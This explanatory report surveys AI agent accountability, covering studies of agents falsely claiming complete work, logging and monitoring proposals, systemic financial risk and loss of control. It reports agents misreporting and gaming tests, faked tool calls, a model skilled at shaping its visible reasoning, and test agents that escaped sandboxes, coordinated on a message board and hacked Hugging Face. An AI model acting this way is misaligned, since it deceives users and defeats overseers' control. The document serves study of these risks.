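Even a well-documented agent can give its user a false account of what it did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases one complaint in which an agent reported a job as done, and the user later discovered that it had not updated one of the 15 files. The study found agents misreporting their own actions in 679 user reports, or 10.3% of its sample.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens on a demanding task. They asked agents running on 12 models to review a collection of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files always fitted into the model's working memory. A program then checked the transcript, the full record of the agent's actions, to see which files the agent had opened. The check was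 lenient and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. The researchers had also planted defects in the files.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Agent left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Agent left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Agent left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

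The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users would at least know to check. The other 988 runs are more worrying because in 622 of them (63%), the agent left at least one file unopened without telling the user. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose incomplete reviews. Six of the models also did the task with instructions to delegate parts of it to subagents, which are agents started by the main one. They opened more files, but failed to disclose 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model.

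These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. The test has only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false reports. They also developed the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. But even if false reports are less common in everyday work, a user who sees only the final message can't tell them from honest ones.

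Evidence from real use supports this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, often by announcing success too early. Corrections and objections became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving false reports grew. This growth wasn't statistically significant within editor-based tools or command-line tools alone, so part of it may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where false reports are more common. The study also misses false reports that developers didn't notice.

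Training may be one cause. If the people or programs that grade a model see only its final report, a convincing claim of success can score as well as real success, and admitting a gap may lower the score. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents gave more deceptive reports under pressure. In one coding task, an agent was told in its prompt that honestly reporting that the code was unmodified would bring an immediate penalty, and it overstated what it had finished.

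Developers are trying to make models report their work more honestly, with mixed results. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic also found weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, because it is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

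An agent can also invent a process that makes someone else seem responsible. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the chatbot Grok told a user over several months that human teams were reviewing suggested edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. It gave ticket numbers and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, but it had no access to such a system. A user who believes this may wait for a reply from people who have never seen the request.

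### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Since an agent's own account is unreliable, other people need independent ways to find out what it did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It calls for more research on all three before anyone makes them compulsory, largely because they reduce privacy.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a watermark on an image or a line of code in a request to a website. It might show only that an agent was involved, or identify the particular agent. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A bank could then refuse transfers from agents without a trusted identifier. But an agent can leave the identifier off and click through a website as a person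 would. A detailed card may also expose the user's name and goals.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, usually with other software. It can block an action or pause it, for example until the user confirms a large payment. The deployer doesn't have to store anything, just as a messaging service can filter out abuse without keeping the conversations. This makes monitoring less intrusive than logging, although the software still inspects everything the agent does. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, and could miss a hiring agent that slowly becomes biased, because the agent might never break such a rule.

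Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened. The deployer's log can cover the whole task, while a service such as a flight-booking site can log only the requests it receives. Chan and colleagues point out that companies may have to keep logs long after the agent has stopped running, because some harms take years to appear.

Logs also threaten privacy. If an agent has access to someone's mailbox and calendar, its log can reveal much of that person's daily life, and a government or company could use it for surveillance. Chan and colleagues suggest recording less about low-risk tasks and giving most investigators only totals or records without names. A regulator could get identifiable records by showing a compelling need. Some providers already promise business customers that they won't keep logs of their models' inputs and outputs.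 This protects trade secrets but can leave too little evidence to settle a later dispute.

None of the measures works well when people download a model and run the agent themselves, because there is no deployer between them and the model. Websites and banks could still require identifiers, but users might then have to rely on a few approved companies.

### One wrong purchase

A small mistake shows how these records would help. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), someone asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart. OpenAI made both the model and the agent, so there were few companies to blame.

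Suppose instead that a bank offers its customers a shopping assistant, set up on a software firm's agent platform that uses another company's model. A customer asks the assistant to find cheap eggs, and an online grocer charges her card. The grocer's log shows a valid order from a valid account but, without an identifier, not whether the customer or the assistant placed it. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) describes this problem for online activity in general.

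| What happened | Record that would show it | Who is probably at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The customer approved an accurate checkout screen | The screen and her approval | Customer |
| The bank had switched off approval for purchases | History of the bank's settings | Bank (deployer) |
| The bank required approval, but the platform skipped it | The settings and the platform's log | Software firm (agent builder) |
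| The model received an instruction not to buy and ordered anyway | The model's exact input and output | Model maker, and perhaps whoever relied on the instruction alone |
| A web page contained hidden text telling agents to buy | A copy of the page as the agent read it | Attacker, and perhaps whoever should have blocked the text |
| The assistant asked for a price, but the grocer recorded an order | The assistant's request and the grocer's log | Grocer |

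The most useful record would be a complete log of the checkout step, including everything the model received, the action it chose, the settings at the time and any approval. This would settle every case except the grocer's error, which requires a comparison with the grocer's own log. The exact input matters because an instruction can drop out of it, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox. No one could tell from a log of only the final action whether the model ignored the rule or never received it.

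There may be no single party with the complete record. The bank has the settings, the software firm has the platform's log, and the model maker may have kept nothing. Each also has a reason not to volunteer evidence against itself. The companies could solve much of this by agreeing in their contracts who must keep which records and for how long.

A record of the user's approval at checkout would also simplify the dispute, because the main question would then be whether the screen described the order accurately. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent asks the user before it completes a purchase, while Comet continues without asking once the user has started it.

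The log can show what caused the purchase, but people still have to decide who should pay. More than one party may have made a mistake, for example if a model ignored an instruction and a bank had no approval step. Tang and Saadé write that existing law offers only partial guidance because it often depends on intent or on the limits of someone's authority, and neither is clear for an AI agent. Some of the experts they consulted would assign responsibility before deployment, much as manufacturers are strictly liable for certain defects.

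Who bears responsibility affects how companies use agents. If deployers bear all of it, they will adopt agents cautiously, and if platforms bear it, they may severely limit what agents can do. If nobody clearly bears it, victims may get no compensation. Tang and Saadé cite an American case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in which the Federal Trade Commission signalled that a large company can't escape responsibility by blaming a supplier's technology. The case didn't involve AI agents, but if regulators took the same approach to the eggs example, the customer could complain to the bank, and the bank would have to pursue its suppliers.

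### What software can record

Agents should be easier to hold to account than people in one respect, because software can record its actions far more fully. An agent's log can contain the exact text it opened, whereas a recruiter who skims a CV leaves no record of which lines she read. Chan and colleagues note that agents may be easier to monitor than people because agents' activity passes through a deployer. The study of false reports by Smyth and colleagues relied on records of what agents did. The records let them check 1,140 reviews for unopened files without guessing at intentions, which would be almost impossible with human reviewers.

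Many users don't get such a record. Only 10 of the 30 products in the index provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed traces. Records can also take too long to review. The agent in the earlier invented example takes 50,000 actions a month, and a person would need about 139 hours to review them at ten seconds each.

Software therefore has to read most of the logs. A coding tool could compare each final report with the log and list beside the report any files the agent never opened, which would have exposed all 622 misleading reports in the test. This check wouldn't catch an agent that opened a file and misunderstood it, or explain why the model chose an action. Agents can also help investigators match records from several services, although Tang and Saadé warn that attackers may plant false clues for the agents to find.

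A log is good evidence only if the agent can't tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues recount that after agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, the evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The shopping assistant can't edit the grocer's log, which is another reason to keep that log as well as the bank's.

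## When do failures of agents become systemic risks?

If a bank's shopping assistant orders a dozen eggs that a customer didn't want, the mistake is a matter for her and the bank. If every large bank's assistant ran on the same model and misread the same web page on the same morning, grocers would get millions of unwanted orders at once. Each order would be no worse than the first, but the shops could not cope with them all. Most people would call that a systemic failure, though the term has at least three meanings in debates about AI.

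### Three meanings of one term

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the models.

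Bengio and colleagues focus on society rather than the model. They use "systemic risks" to mean broad effects on work and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Systemic risk in its oldest, financial sense is the risk that one institution's failure spreads to others until the whole system may collapse, leaving people unable to make payments or get loans. Three invented events show how much the choice of meaning matters.

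| Event | AI Act | Safety report | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps someone design a chemical weapon | Yes | No, malicious use | No |
| Agents take over junior office work and young people can't find jobs | Perhaps, if the most capable models are the cause | Yes | No |
| A fault in one model stops payments at 40 banks | Yes, if it is one of the most capable models | No, a malfunction | Yes |

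The academic literature uses "systemic risk" even more loosely. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it, drawn from 86 documents selected from the 1,781 screened. The categories include the economy, democracy and the environment, but also control, discrimination, security and warfare. One covers harms to non-humans, including the creation of AI systems that can suffer.

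Uuk and colleagues' account of systemic risk includes most of the other categories of AI risk, partly because they also searched for "existential", "catastrophic" and "societal" risks. They set out to describe how researchers use the term "systemic risk" and did not judge how plausible any of the risks are.

They also found that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source. This description fits harm to jobs or democracy better than it fits a banking crisis, which can develop over a weekend. The financial meaning of systemic risk is the most useful for studying failures of agents because it includes specific mechanisms that researchers can test.

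### One fault and 100 firms

The simplest mechanism is a shared fault. Suppose 100 firms use agents to handle payments, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same month is

$$P(X \geq 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^k \times 0.99^{100-k} \approx 0.000000076$$

where X is the number of firms that fail. That is about one in 13 million. If all 100 firms instead rely on one model with a 1% chance of failure, all of them fail together with a probability of 1%.

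Both arrangements average one failure a month, so a regulator who inspected the firms one at a time would find nothing wrong with the second.

The table adds a third arrangement, in which the firms split almost equally among three models that fail independently. In the last column, damage is assumed to grow with the square of the number of firms that fail together, so ten simultaneous failures do 100 times as much damage as one. The exact rule is a guess, but damage probably grows faster than the number of failures, because a customer whose bank is down can use another bank's card only if that bank is still working.

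| Arrangement | Average failures a month | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent systems | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero | 2 |
| Three models | 1 | 3% | 1 in a million | 34 |
| One model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

When firms use three models instead of one, a large failure is three times as likely, but each failure affects only about a third of the firms. The expected damage falls by two-thirds but is still 17 times as high as with independent systems.

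Real firms would fall between these cases, since they give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. Even if the common model accounted for only a tenth of each firm's risk, all 100 would fail together with a probability of 0.1%, about 13,000 times the probability of ten or more failures if their risks were independent.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The market for agents looks more like the three-model case than the independent one. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This overstates the concentration in one respect, because each family contains several models and a bad update to one may not affect the others. The index counts products, so it can't show how many hospitals or banks depend on each family.

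The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, provides more direct evidence from finance. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide the AI in 53% of the systems that firms consider most important. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that three suppliers account for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. Many risk departments may therefore be relying on assurances from the same few suppliers.

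About 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, not just agents.

Shared suppliers caused large failures before agents were common. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. A crash is obvious, but an agent with a faulty model might keep working and make thousands of plausible but wrong payments before anyone noticed.

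Britain has a legal regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that the regime's powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister expected the government to choose the first suppliers for supervision before the end of the year.

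### Errors that travel

A systemic failure can also start with a single agent. Suppose a wholesaler's agent misreads a delivery notice and tells its customers' agents that cooking oil is running short. Some of them place extra orders and pass the warning on. Let R be the average number of further agents that each misled agent misleads. If R is below 1, the expected total is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

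If each agent contacts 20 others and 4% of them act on the warning without checking it, R is 0.8 and the original error misleads five agents on average, including the first. At 6%, R rises to 1.2 and the formula no longer applies. In a large network, about a third of such errors would then keep spreading until there were no new agents left to mislead.

A small drop in checking can therefore turn a local nuisance into a general shortage. Autonomy makes such a drop more likely because no purchasing manager calls the wholesaler to check the story. Persistence gives the error more time to spread if an agent saves the false report in its notes. How often agents accept claims without checking them is unknown, but in the bias experiments by Li and colleagues, later agents often repeated an earlier agent's argument almost word for word.

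The introductory text of the AI Act, which Uuk and colleagues quote, similarly includes a chain reaction that affects a whole city or community as a possible systemic risk. It also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools as influences on the level of risk.

### Feedback in markets and bank runs

Markets add a feedback loop, because each sale changes the price that every other trader sees. If each 1% fall in price leads agents to sell enough to push it down by another 0.5%, an initial fall of 1% eventually grows to 2%. If they push it down by another 0.9% instead, it grows to 10%.

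Simple trading programs, each following its rules, produced a feedback loop on 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash. An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an American share index. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index was down by about 9% at its lowest point and recovered much of the loss the same afternoon.

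People can also create these loops without much help from software. After war broke out with Iran in early 2026, hedge funds with similar positions in British government bonds sold at the same time. Their net borrowing against those bonds fell by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The selling amplified the rise in bond yields in some markets, although trading continued throughout. The effect of agents should therefore be compared with a market where traders already copy one another.

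Agents could have a larger effect on bank deposits, because most savers are slow to move their money. Even without agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up such runs. An agent with a standing instruction to keep a family's savings safe can monitor the news overnight and move the money by morning, even if no one panics.

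Faster withdrawals mainly make a bank run more severe, because the central bank has less time to lend to the bank or find a buyer for it. They also make a run more likely if agents using the same model react to the same rumour. But an agent could check whether deposit insurance covers the whole balance and, if it does, leave the money where it is, which frightened people often fail to do. The design of ordinary savings agents could therefore matter a lot, and a bank can't control which ones its customers choose.

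### Collusion without instructions

Companies that collude normally agree to keep prices high. Agents might keep prices high without an agreement, because they can respond to a price cut so quickly that undercutting a rival is pointless.

Suppose two sellers each earn $10,000 a week at a high price. A seller who cuts the price earns $18,000 a week until the other follows, after which both earn $6,000. If the rival takes a week to respond, the cut brings in an extra $8,000 in the first week and then costs $4,000 a week, so it pays only if the price war ends within two weeks. If the rival's agent checks prices every hour, the extra profit shrinks to about $48. Persistence also helps keep prices high, because an agent needs a record of past prices to punish a cut.

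In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with each other. They responded to a price cut with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to high prices.

Those programs had to learn by trial and error, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that agents based on language models reached such prices quickly and without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of their prompts substantially affected how high the prices went. This is awkward for competition authorities, because a manager could raise prices across a market by writing a harmless-looking sentence about long-term profit.

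Financial markets may have the same problem. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by responding to one another's trades.

All of these markets were artificial. Collusion is easier with a few sellers and stable demand than in a market where a new competitor can arrive at any time. If pricing agents did raise rents or food prices across a country, that would be systemic in the social sense, but the financial system would keep working.

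In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading programs might learn that they can benefit from amplifying a shock (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE speech monsters in the deep*, 2024). For example, a program that had already bet on falling prices could profit by making them fall further. In November 2026, he also warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (the availability of buyers when others need to sell) (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

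### What financial authorities have found

So far, these are mostly warnings about the future. In March 2026, the Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms used advanced AI, including agents, for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One important reason was that firms thought the systems too unpredictable and too hard to interpret for such work.

The Bank of England record also explains why this caution may not last. A firm weighs its own gains against its own risks. It doesn't bear the losses from the extra payment fraud or sharper market movements that its agents cause elsewhere, so it may adopt agents sooner than is good for the system as a whole.

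The autumn survey measured how far adoption had gone. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the shares of firms that use agents at four levels of autonomy, and a firm can appear at more than one level:

- 80% use agents to support decisions that people still control.
- 46% use agents that can act within defined restrictions.
- 22% use agents with conditional autonomy.
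- 2% use agents with broad autonomy.

The last figure represents roughly two firms, since there were about 100 respondents. Fewer than 10% expected to let agents carry out trades within a year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI from making trading decisions on its own. In November 2026, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

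Surveys can show how many agents are in use but not how a market full of them would behave, so the Bank of England is running simulations. Business Quarter reports that in Project Logos, run jointly with the Bank for International Settlements, agents act as portfolio managers in artificial markets. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the Bank's staff are also trying to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Simulations suit this question because researchers can change the model or its instructions while keeping the news the same. But artificial traders may fail to reproduce much of what real ones would do in a crisis.

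International guidance is further behind. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* and has since finalised them. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), they cover governance, the management of AI systems over their lifetime, cyber risk and outside suppliers.

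The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and that the Board did not design them for risks from frontier models, although some would help. Yet by the end of August, the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, was writing to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about those models (Regulation Tomorrow, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*, 2026). Guidance for individual firms also does little to address failures that arise between firms.

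### Jobs

Job losses would be a systemic risk in the social sense of the term, and the evidence for them is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other causes were at least partly responsible.

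Very little of this evidence separates the effects of agents from those of other AI. Measures of exposure generally reflect whether AI could do the tasks in a job, not whether an employer uses a chatbot, an agent or neither. The French decline also began around the release of ChatGPT, well before agents were in wide use.

Agents may affect hiring differently from chatbots. When a chatbot drafts an email, a junior employee still has to send it and deal with the reply, while an agent can do all three. To test this, researchers would have to compare hiring at similar firms that gave staff the same model, some as a chatbot and others as an agent.

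### Diversity, circuit breakers and time

The calculations above assume that agents with the same model behave alike, but firms can make their agents more diverse. Two banks' agents may react differently to the same news if they have different data, instructions and limits on each trade. Using several suppliers would also help, provided their models make different mistakes.

It is doubtful that different models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If errors were spread at random over three wrong answers, they would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

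Different models can also share biases in a market. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents buy from other agents, every model showed a severe bias toward the first offer it received. Responding quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Buying models from three suppliers may therefore protect a firm less than it would if the models failed independently.

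Circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far or too fast, don't depend on the agents being diverse. In the Flash Crash, the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover when trading resumed. But many individual shares trade elsewhere, and some kept falling to absurd prices. A pause works best if it covers every market the agents can reach.

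Bank withdrawals are harder to pause, because blocking them may confirm the rumour that started the run, and customers still have bills to pay. Breeden has raised the possibility of guardrails for agents similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, and of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. She doubts people could realistically approve everything an agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

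Financial buffers work whatever causes the shock. After a crisis in British government bonds in 2022, regulators required the pension investment funds at its centre to hold more liquid assets. Those funds remained resilient during the market turmoil of early 2026. The same reserves would help if AI agents started a sell-off.

Slow adoption may give regulators time to put such measures in place. Over half of financial firms in one global survey were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved past the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. Some institutions also restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts, which would slow an automated bank run. Slow adoption would also help workers, who can retrain or change occupations more easily over ten years than over two.

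It is uncertain how soon failures of agents could become systemic risks. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden noted that the length of software task AI models could complete doubled about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and may now be growing faster still. Firms held back from using agents partly because they were unreliable, so better models could remove that obstacle for many firms at once. Firms also already depend on a few suppliers, and a failure at one of them could happen before agents start trading.

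## How do agents change the risk of losing human control?

Loss of control is the risk that AI agents won't stop when someone uses a circuit breaker or kill switch, or that nobody will realise in time that they should be stopped. Researchers had warned about this for years, mostly on theoretical grounds. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. The damage was limited. Experts disagree about whether to blame the agents' training or OpenAI's security.

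### Two ways to define it

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts.

Under this definition, people have lost control of an agent if nobody can reliably stop it, even if it hasn't yet done any harm. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

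Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade events by their outcome instead. They use two scales, severity and persistence. By persistence they mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm, not how long an agent keeps running. The result is three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily. The harm stays below the economic threshold that American agencies use for events of national importance.
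- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Suppose the hiring agent ignores the recruiter's first two messages cancelling the search and stops only at the third. She couldn't reliably stop it, so the panel's definition arguably applies. Stix and colleagues would call this a Deviation, because a few unwanted emails do little harm. The panel's definition is more useful for spotting danger early, while the three degrees help people decide how strongly to respond.

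However, the middle degree is so wide that it could include both a week-long power cut and a disaster that killed millions, as long as people eventually contained it. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of people because it is so uncertain. The scale therefore doesn't cover the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

Lawmakers also have to define loss of control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it to include behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which could cover many ordinary bugs. The Singapore Consensus includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control.

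### Three conditions

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, describes three conditions that researchers have long warned could together cause a loss of control: an agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing it, and its environment doesn't stop it.

Suppose the hiring agent got high scores in training whenever its queue of applications was short. It might have learned to shorten the queue by deleting applications, which is a misaligned goal. To act on that goal, the agent also needs the capability to work out how to delete them and an environment that allows it, such as full access to the mailbox. With read-only access, the agent would have the same goal but couldn't delete the applications.

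The chance of losing control in this way is the product of three factors:

$$P = P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{capability} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{environment} \mid \text{goal, capability})$$

Each factor after the first is the probability of its condition given the earlier ones. Removing any one condition prevents the loss, but the three are not independent, because a more capable agent may find gaps in an environment that would have contained a weaker one.

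Autonomy mainly affects the environment, while persistence affects all three conditions.

| Condition | Effect of more autonomy | Effect of more persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Little direct effect, because the goal usually comes from training | The goal can drift during a long task, or come from another agent's notes |
| Capability | The agent can use the skills it has without waiting for anyone | It has more time to search for a way through, and later agents can continue its work |
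| Environment | Nobody approves each step | Passwords and messages remain available after a task ends |

Persistence matters especially when many agents can share what they find. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of discovering a gap in their restrictions. If they work separately, an average of 1.2 agents escape those restrictions. The chance that at least one finds the gap is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the first to find it can leave a note for the others, all 1,200 can use it, and the average number that escape rises to about 840, although none of them has become more capable. The 0.1% figure is hypothetical, but about 1,200 agents at OpenAI did use a channel like this to share what they found.

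*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's brief, describes misaligned goals as one way humans could lose control of AI. Stix and colleagues add malfunctions as a second. For example, an agent running a power grid might misread a sensor and cut the supply. Better-aligned goals wouldn't rule out such a failure. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting an agent's tools and permissions and taking particular care with high-stakes uses, partly because researchers still understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly.

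### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit the agents' effects on the outside world. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but agents in them could reach a shared internal service for installing software. The fullest account of the incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

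On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on this service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they began using the service as a message board. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

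By 26 June, agents had administrator access to the service, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuild was complete on 8 July, and that same day agents regained internet access and set up a new board.

By then, OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests. In one of them, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

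Agents that were stuck began looking for help outside OpenAI's systems. On 9 July, one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, but found nothing useful. On 10 July, another found passwords that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster.

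Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

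People had chosen the task, reduced the safeguards and built the sandboxes. But as the UN panel points out, no human directed the individual steps. Nobody told the agents to communicate, go online or attack Hugging Face.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but later evidence suggests a different explanation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the week from 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats.

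Most agents already had the correct flag. Some had read online that the test also checks whether an agent found it by the intended method, so they kept working to pass that check. But OpenAI's version had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

The number of agents involved surprised the investigators. About 1,200 used the message board, and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to findings quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands, which is higher than the investigators' count.)

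The agents also influenced one another. One agent wrote that the task didn't authorise real harm and stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI had given all of them the same kind of task, so the set-up alone doesn't explain why they acted differently.

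On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was probably a Deviation, because people contained it and the known damage was limited. OpenAI also reports significant costs and delays to its research but gives no total. The incident came closer to meeting the panel's definition, because people failed to constrain the agents for weeks before stopping them.

Three independent researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises, without payment from the company. They didn't examine the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster, so the account of both comes from OpenAI.

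### The UK tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident a few days later, during a cybersecurity test in which agents had access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. So it would be misleading to treat the nine runs as independent evidence that Mythos 5 misbehaves about 21% of the time.

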